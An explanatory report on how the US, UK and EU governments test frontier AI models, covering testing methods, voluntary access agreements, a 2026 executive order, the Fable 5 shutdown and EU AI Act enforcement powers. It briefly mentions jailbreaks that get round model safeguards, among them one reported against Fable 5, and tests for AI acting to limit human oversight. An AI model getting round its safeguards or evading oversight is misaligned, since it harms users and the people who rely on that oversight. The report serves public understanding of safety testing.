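# Government red-teaming of frontier AI models in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

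## What government red-teaming is and who runs it

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and computer-security firms adopted it for staged break-ins. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Government red-teaming is red-teaming that the state does or prompts others to do. A public body may attack a model with its own staff, pay others to do it, invite anyone to try, or get the developer to hire outsiders.

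The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body whose remit includes this work, and these bodies look for many of the same dangers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists four areas of testing: misuse, above all help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber attacks; the effects of AI on people and society, such as the manipulation of beliefs; whether AI systems can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight; and how well developers' safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters on its inputs and outputs.

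### Benchmark, capability evaluation, red-teaming, audit

People often call any test of an AI model "red-teaming", but these tests differ in what they can find. For example, a government that wants to know how dangerous OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is could learn different things from different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an evaluation of Astra on 28 September 2026, according to its list of output, *Updates on AISI's work*.

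It could start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions marked in a fixed way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Putting them to Astra would show how accurately the model answers and how often it declines, and the results could be compared with those of other models. But a model whose training text included the questions can score well without having the skill. Scale did not release the DualChem questions because of this problem, which is called overfitting. A score also may not show how a model reached its answer. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a series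 of actions by itself) that books a flight. Testers who check only that the booking is right can miss a huge mistake along the way.

A capability evaluation goes further and tests what Astra can do at its best, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers would give the model software tools, vary their instructions and allow it many attempts, a process called elicitation. In one common format, "capture the flag", they hide a piece of text in a computer system and see whether the model can get to it. They might also run a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search.

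Such an evaluation can underestimate or overestimate what Astra can do. If the elicitation is weak, testers will miss capabilities that a determined user could draw out, and the AI Security Institute conceded in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. Testers can overestimate Astra if they tune their set-up on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A result that testers got with the safeguards off does not show whether a member of the public could get the same from the released product.

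Red-teaming in the narrow sense means having people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Experts in fields such as biology or fraud would spend hours working with Astra. UK AISI distinguishes two styles: in scenario-based probing, the expert works through the steps of a particular plot, while in goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model will go. A red team might also search for a universal jailbreak, one technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. Red-teaming examines subjects in depth, but it takes a lot of human time and covers fewer subjects than automated tests do. UK AISI's testers also usually tried each scenario only once. If a red team fails to make Astra misbehave, a different team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed.

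An audit instead examines the company. An auditor would check whether OpenAI has the controls it promised or the law requires, and whether anyone acts on the findings. The clearest recent American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that the heads of several AI firms signed in September 2026. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that signatories should keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent assessments, and send the audit reports to a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. OpenAI could do all of this and Astra could still have a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

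The four overlap in practice. UK AISI counts expert red-teaming among its evaluation methods, and a benchmark is often a low-effort first stage of a capability evaluation. None of the four certifies that a system is safe, and in October 2024 the institute considered the science too new for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance of safety.

### Why governments test at all

Developers already test their own models and know them best, but one reason for governments to test them too is that governments hold sensitive information that most companies lack. To tell whether an answer from Astra brings someone closer to a weapon, a tester needs to understand how such a person would proceed and where they would get stuck. UK AISI calls this risk modelling and says it often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. Even with this information,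 testers cannot safely try out the worst outcomes, so they measure harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill and need experts to confirm that the stand-ins represent it fairly.

The US testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes agreements that allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government taking part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies.

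The more familiar argument for government testing is independence. A public tester has no product to launch and can examine risks that a developer would rather leave alone. Private evaluators are in a weaker position because the big AI companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. But public testers' independence has limits too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose next models it needs to test. A public tester can also be very close to politicians, even if it is independent of the industry.

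Some decisions can be taken only by governments. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (December 2026) shows how directly testers can inform a minister who takes them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on conversations with UK AISI and the heads of AI companies when he warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. He had the institute publish its briefing letter to him, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

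Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn questioned, in comments to the Associated Press, what would be left for government testers to do if the largest companies build their own evaluation systems and also hire outside evaluators. His doubt applies most to tests that any competent firm could run, such as a public benchmark, and much less when a test depends on intelligence about real attackers or a minister needs an answer that the developer has not paid for.

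### The three bodies

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the institute's list, it had begun pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing models before their public release, by 5 February 2024. Its published work suggests that the new name brought a smaller change than ministers implied when they presented it as a sharper focus on national security and crime. The institute's work already covered criminal misuse in October 2024, and its research on society continued under the new name, with a study in September 2025 of what chatbots tell voters and one in April 2026 on flattery by language models.

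The clearer shift at the AI Security Institute is from measuring dangers towards reducing them. In 2024 the institute described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its current statement of purpose adds developing and testing "risk mitigations", and in February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants from a fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend). It is hard to say whether the renaming caused this shift. The institute remains a research body inside a government department, with no regulatory powers over developers.

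President Biden's executive order on AI led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested parties together in a consortium. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said innovators would no longer be limited by standards that, in his view, had served as cover for censorship and regulation.

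The renaming did change the mandate. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its evaluations were to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks to national security. It also took on two new tasks: examining foreign rivals' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* nonetheless relayed the judgement that the core mission continued under a new name. That has held up for testing, as CAISI was still evaluating unreleased models in May 2026. Executive Order 14409 has since added a classified cyber-capability threshold that defines "covered frontier models".

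On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so it covers the same technology. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also closely matches the portions of the June 2025 list that the research-policy organisation SSTI and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduced. Apart from the new vocabulary, almost the only visible edit is that "NIST staff" has replaced a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

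The line of command did change that autumn. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. It is too early for either prediction to have come true, but the change bears more directly on the centre's independence than its new title does.

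The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024. It supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Office could do little more than receive information and hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Testing is one of the Office's tools for enforcing the law, whereas it is nearly all of the work at UK AISI and CAISSI.

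### Four ways of organising the tests

In in-house testing, government employees test the models themselves. The government decides what to look for, keeps its methods private and retains the skills its staff develop. It also has to compete with AI companies for staff, and budgets vary widely. UK AISI, the fullest example of this approach, has about eight times as much money as CAISI.

In contracted testing, a public body brings in an outside organisation to do all or part of the work. DualChem is a loose example, in which Scale and the US centre worked under a joint research agreement. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied the expertise in building tests. In the EU, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The public body still decides what to test, but it may come to rely on a contractor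 that also works for the developers.

In an open challenge, the organiser publishes a task, often with a prize or bounty, and anyone who qualifies can attempt it. UK AISI opened a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations and for agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Open challenges attract people whom recruiters would have missed, but they are poorly suited to work on classified threats or to models that developers want to keep secret until launch.

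In the last arrangement, the developer hires an external evaluator to test its own model, and the state requires or encourages this. The White House Accord encourages such testing, while the AI Act requires it. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that a company with a very capable model has to use outside experts to test it. This arrangement saves public money and can cover more models than a small institute could test. Its weakness is that the company being tested chooses and pays the evaluator.

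### From access to effect

A testing programme, whoever runs it, goes through roughly these steps.

1. Get access. Testers need the model itself, ideally before release and in a version without its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISSI negotiate for this with developers, while the AI Office can demand it.

2. Choose the testers. The options are public staff, contractors, the open public and evaluators whom developers hire, and many programmes mix them.

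3. Run the tests. UK AISI works out its methods in advance, down to a draft report, because a launch date may leave little time once the model arrives. Its plan in 2024 had three tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work, and a serious one to full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, over several weeks. With models that act by themselves, testers must also keep the test from spilling into the outside world.

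4. Get weaknesses fixed. Testers tell the developer what they found, in enough detail to repair it but without giving away the whole method, and then ideally test again.

5. Report the results. Ministers, other agencies and the public need different versions, since a full account of a weakness can serve as instructions for using it.

6. Judge the effect. A programme can find many faults and still leave the danger where it was, so somebody has to ask whether the risk went down.

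## Getting access by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

No American or British law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing. The testing centres in both countries have to ask for access and agree terms with each company, whereas the European Union has made access a legal duty. Since June 2026 the US has also had a second, more secretive arrangement, and people disagree about whether a company can refuse it in practice.

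### How the agreements work

The American agreements are memoranda of understanding between a developer and the testing centre. These memoranda set out what the two parties intend to do together, usually with no penalty if one of them stops. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration kept both but renegotiated the terms, which according to NIST now reflect instructions from the Commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the two partnerships as ongoing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the total to five developers. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among them.

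The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period, so the time testers get before release probably depends on when the developer wants to launch.

Developers also decide which version of a model to supply. NIST says they "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. The choice greatly affects what the tests can find, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyber attack learns little from a refusal. A refusal that holds in the laboratory may also fail once many people try to get around it.

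A private evaluator would find the classified part of the work hardest to copy. CAISI gets expertise for that part from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which it convenes and whose members regularly give feedback. The arrangement also spares the developer from negotiating with each agency.

A company that declines breaks no law, and NIST mentions no sanction. A developer also does not have to act on the results. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company could launch a model despite a worrying finding. Refusing may still hurt a company's business. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that companies which stay out of government review risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order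 Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the federal government is a significant customer for many of them.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, which shows that companies do hand over models without a law requiring it. But NIST's total is only a rough guide to early access, because it appears to combine tests before release with tests after release and other research. NIST also doesn't give the number of separate models or how many arrived without safeguards. Publication of US results later stopped, which makes the total harder to check.

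### Executive Order 14409

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did much to change the administration's mind about how closely it should examine frontier models. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before others had the same tool.

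The White House then drafted an order to give the government early access to such models. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made this compulsory. In May, President Trump declined to sign a later draft, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version with a 30-day period on 2 June 2026. The signed order also requires the agencies to consult the Commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, among other officials.

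Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the arrangement for frontier models, which begins with a classified benchmark. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to develop the benchmark: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had to decide how to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and what level of capability makes it a "covered frontier model".

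The benchmark concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside section 3, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements for early access to it.

The director of the NSA decides on designation in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The text is somewhat unclear about what exactly the director decides. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean that the NSA sets the threshold, while lawyers writing in Mondaq read it as giving the director the final say on which models meet the threshold. The difference may matter little in practice, since an agency that helps write a secret test and sets the pass mark has most of the influence either way.

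Developers come in at the next stage, which is voluntary. The order provides for a framework under which a company can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.

2. If the model does count, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model early, for example to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

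3. It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when partners can get access, not when the model launches publicly. If a developer handed over a covered model on 1 March and the government used the whole period, partners could start work on 31 March and the public would get the model some time after that. Fenwick therefore warns that the practical delay can be longer than 30 days.

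Thirty days is still a short time for testing. On the schedule that UK AISI planned in 2024, it would cover the automated tests, the manual follow-up and perhaps the start of full expert red-teaming. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have allowed little more than the automated tests.

Section 3 also has no provision for bad results, and it gives no official the power to delay a launch or require a fix. The government learns about the model and has a say in who gets it first, but it must rely on persuasion or another law to do anything more.

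Defenders of the order most often cite the last part, section 3(c), which bars any reading of the section that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the ban covers only "this section" and does not restrict the government's powers under other laws. Section 5 also contains the usual statement that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that felt forced to take part would need some other legal ground for its complaint.

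The order gives CAISI no lead role, although the centre had already run more than 40 evaluations. Instead, the three lead agencies must consult the Commerce secretary through the director of NIST. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead evaluation, and that Congress should define each agency's job by statute because spies, cyber defenders and measurement scientists do different work. The case for CAISI is strongest for risks other than hacking, because the NSA has hacking expertise that a standards institute would struggle to match.

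### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this to reporters but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials arranged to brief companies on 4 August. Like the order, the framework concerns hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability that the government invites the labs to join.

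It isn't clear how much the companies knew beforehand. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said the same three companies and Meta had yet to see the details on the day of the meeting. Both reports can be true if the final text differed from the draft.

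A classified benchmark needs secrecy, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. This doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. According to tportal, an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House in September asking it to release the text. Several senators also wrote to ask for information. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and who has access to the text. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

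The secrecy puts developers that were not briefed at a disadvantage. A large company that attended the briefing can plan a launch around the rules, while Semafor notes that a company without a briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to a process it has not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same point about open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. They have a particular reason to want to see the rules beforehand, because once they publish a model for anyone to download, they cannot take it back if officials object.

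As a partial remedy, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would let developers know whether to expect a review while the red-teaming questions stay classified. This seems workable. The screen would be cruder than the NSA's test and would sometimes flag models that turn out to be harmless, but a small company would at least know whether it needs to contact the government.

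Only one model is publicly known to have gone to the government for review since officials finished the framework. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". He did not say how long the review took or whether it changed the launch. There may be others, because neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place, according to CBS News.

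### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. He made his case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) and returned to the subject in an October article for Lawfare, a website on national-security law. He bases his argument more on what the government did in the weeks after Trump signed the order than on the order itself.

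On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for general use. An Amazon researcher then found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, that might help attackers. Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" (letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and it cut off all its customers because it could not easily separate the foreign ones. Anthropic objected that the same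 jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 without an export licence. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed this at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that the company said it did not want such government access to become the "long-term default". OpenAI also said that cooperating was the best way to reach wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

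Conner accepts that none of these steps alone creates a licensing system, but he argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, without a law from Congress. The shutdown of Fable and Mythos also serves as a threat to any other developer that considers refusing a request.

Some people on the right came to the same view earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says its writer predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary preapproval system, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *License To Model*, written by lawyers, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the framework and says it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* uses the phrase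 "shadow AI policy" for a series of interventions in individual companies' affairs without clear rules.

Others read the order's text as setting up a voluntary scheme. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software and AI companies, welcomes the order as a "voluntary and phased approach". George Ng, co-founder of the content-moderation company GGWP, sees it as a way for agencies to spot serious cyber risks early without an approval regime. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not have created a licensing requirement even if he had wanted one, because that would take a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power. It adds that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require licences without that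 authority.

This legal argument is right about the order, but it is less reassuring than it appears. A court can strike down a requirement only if somebody challenges it, and a company that agrees to a request leaves little for a judge to review. The government also had a statute to rely on in June. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department demand licences, and for two weeks the department required one for Mythos 5. Reddie doubts that this law fits the case. Congress wrote it for goods and information that cross borders, while a model such as Mythos stays on computers in the US and foreigners reach it through the cloud. Nobody has settled whether that is an export. Until a court does, officials can use the power, and section 3(c) does not affect it.

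Of the two episodes from June, the Fable shutdown is more dramatic but is weaker evidence of licensing. The department acted on a reported flaw in a product already on sale, before the framework existed, and none of the accounts above ties the directive to a review that Anthropic had refused. Governments recall unsafe products in many industries that do not require a licence to sell. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

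GPT-5.6 fits his description much better. The government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of an unreleased model, OpenAI gave up its own plan, and the broad launch came after word that officials had agreed. A licensing requirement would have produced much the same sequence. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products at 90 minutes' notice.

The order does not create a licensing system, but for at least one model the government acted as though it had one. Whether this has become normal practice is uncertain. The clearest test would be a developer that declined the review, launched a highly capable model and suffered no consequences, but there is no public example of this. Astra doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI says it took part willingly, and a company under pressure would probably say the same. In September the administration seemed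 to move away from this approach when it endorsed the White House Accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as lighter than the June order and based on corporate self-policing.

For a developer, an informal system can be worse than a formal one. A licensing authority normally has to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, and this arrangement has no public equivalent of any of these. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let officials punish companies they are in conflict with. He had grounds for concern, because the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. Conner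 gives the hypothetical example of the government approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the other's.

He wants the government to keep the power to hold back a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant it openly, for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, testers would know what consequences their findings would have, and developers would know what they were agreeing to when they handed over a model.

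### Access in the United Kingdom

UK AISI operates without a statute or an equivalent of the order. It was testing models before release within about three months of its founding, which it could not have done if it had needed to wait for legislation. It has since formed partnerships with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and Microsoft (May 2026). The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill that would make such arrangements mandatory, so the institute still depends on developers' goodwill.

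Most of the developers concerned are American, so the US government's consent may matter too. As worded, the directive of 12 June treated British officials like any other foreign nationals, and its ban applied to government testers as well as customers. According to Reddie, major US firms and government agencies benefited most when Lutnick relaxed the ban on Mythos 5. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compares the situation with Trident, the British nuclear deterrent, which already relies on American technical support and political backing. She thinks AI could be worse, because the US might deny Britain access to a technology altogether.

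It is not publicly known whether the August framework limits what companies may share with UK AISI. Conner lists the sharing of models with foreign governments among his open questions. The order contains no rule about foreign governments, and its confidentiality terms concern the access that companies give to American officials. Its timetable could still affect the UK, because the American government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, it has to wait until after that period, and US officials may have a say in whether it gets access at all. If giving a model to a foreign testing institute doesn't count as a release to a partner, the two countries could test at the same time.

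The one known case suggests that there is no complete ban, because UK AISI was able to test a model that had been through the American process. It published its evaluation of Astra on 28 September, a few weeks after Altman said that OpenAI had submitted the model to the American review. In the same period, he said that close work with the institutes in both countries would become more important as models improve. The publication date alone doesn't show whether UK AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish, which would have left it less time for testing before launch.

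## Getting access by law in the European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that refuses to open the model for testing. A provider is a company that puts such a model on the EU market. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. For models with systemic risk, the Act sets out a series of steps that starts with the company's own tests and can end with the model leaving the EU market.

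### The provider tests first

Article 55 requires the provider to do the first round of testing, by evaluating the model and carrying out adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the other duties: assessing and reducing the risks, recording and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber attacks. All these duties still apply if the provider releases the model under an open licence. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is one way to show compliance.

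The rules that apply also depend on a model's release date. Providers have a transition period for models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025, so the AI Office may have to apply different rules to two models from the same company.

Under this arrangement the Commission starts with the company's own account of its model. Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected to this in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and proposed that the EU build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Articles 91 and 92 already provide the legal power to do so.

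### From written questions to an evaluation

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask providers in writing for the documents they have to draw up under the Act and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Lawyers writing in Mondaq explain that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the Commission, can ask it to send a request. A business that builds products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint may lead to questions.

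Under Article 92 the AI Office can go further and evaluate the model itself. It first has to consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit. It can then start an evaluation on either of two grounds:

1. It wants to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.

2. It wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a model in the systemic-risk category, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel.

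The Office must ask questions before it tests a model on the compliance ground. On the systemic-risk ground, it can test without asking first and without suspecting the provider of breaking a rule. It doesn't strictly need an alert either, because the words "in particular" allow other reasons to start.

The Act also lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it asks for information, access or corrective measures. Before an evaluation, this dialogue covers the provider's internal testing and safeguards. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, so it will probably use this option often. Providers have a good reason to take part, because if they describe their tests candidly, they might not have to give the Office access to the model.

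UK AISI and the US centre routinely test new models when developers agree. Article 92 applies when written answers are inadequate or a serious risk has come to light, so the Commission might never test most of the models it supervises.

### What the Commission can demand to see

The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces by which software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

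Article 2 of this regulation lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), and the infrastructure that hosts it. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If a company's engineers work with a version that has no safeguards, the Commission can therefore ask for that version too. The US centre gets such versions only when developers choose to supply them.

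The Commission has to issue a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It can set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a company could formally comply while giving testers a connection too slow for thousands of automated attempts. The provider also has to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The main limit on these demands is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A team has a weak case for taking a model's weights if it wants to know whether members of the public can get past the filters, but a much stronger one if it is looking for hidden behaviour, because it may then need to examine what happens inside the model.

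The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions the testers asked. It could then fix only those weaknesses and not similar ones, or learn something about threats that the testers wanted to keep secret. But providers also use logs to notice misuse, so switching them off would make it harder to spot an intruder using a login stolen from a tester. The regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

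### Measures and fines

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider. It can request that the provider comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation. It can request steps to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request", but lawyers writing in Mondaq describe these as powers to require corrections.

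The Commission cannot enforce Article 55 through a simple compliance measure, so it would normally have to evaluate a model before it could make the provider repair a dangerous weakness. Taking the model off the market is the harshest measure, yet it does not require an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary if it had never examined the model.

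A provider can try to settle the matter by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen a case it had closed.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in yearly sales. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include ignoring an information request, giving a misleading answer and obstructing an evaluation. A dangerous test result may be evidence that the provider failed to assess or reduce a risk, but it is not an infringement by itself.

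### The urgent route

All this could take many months, but Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission makes a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

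The Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model before issuing an interim order. But it would have no basis for such an order against a provider that had apparently met all its duties, even if its model seemed dangerous. It would have to use Article 93 instead.

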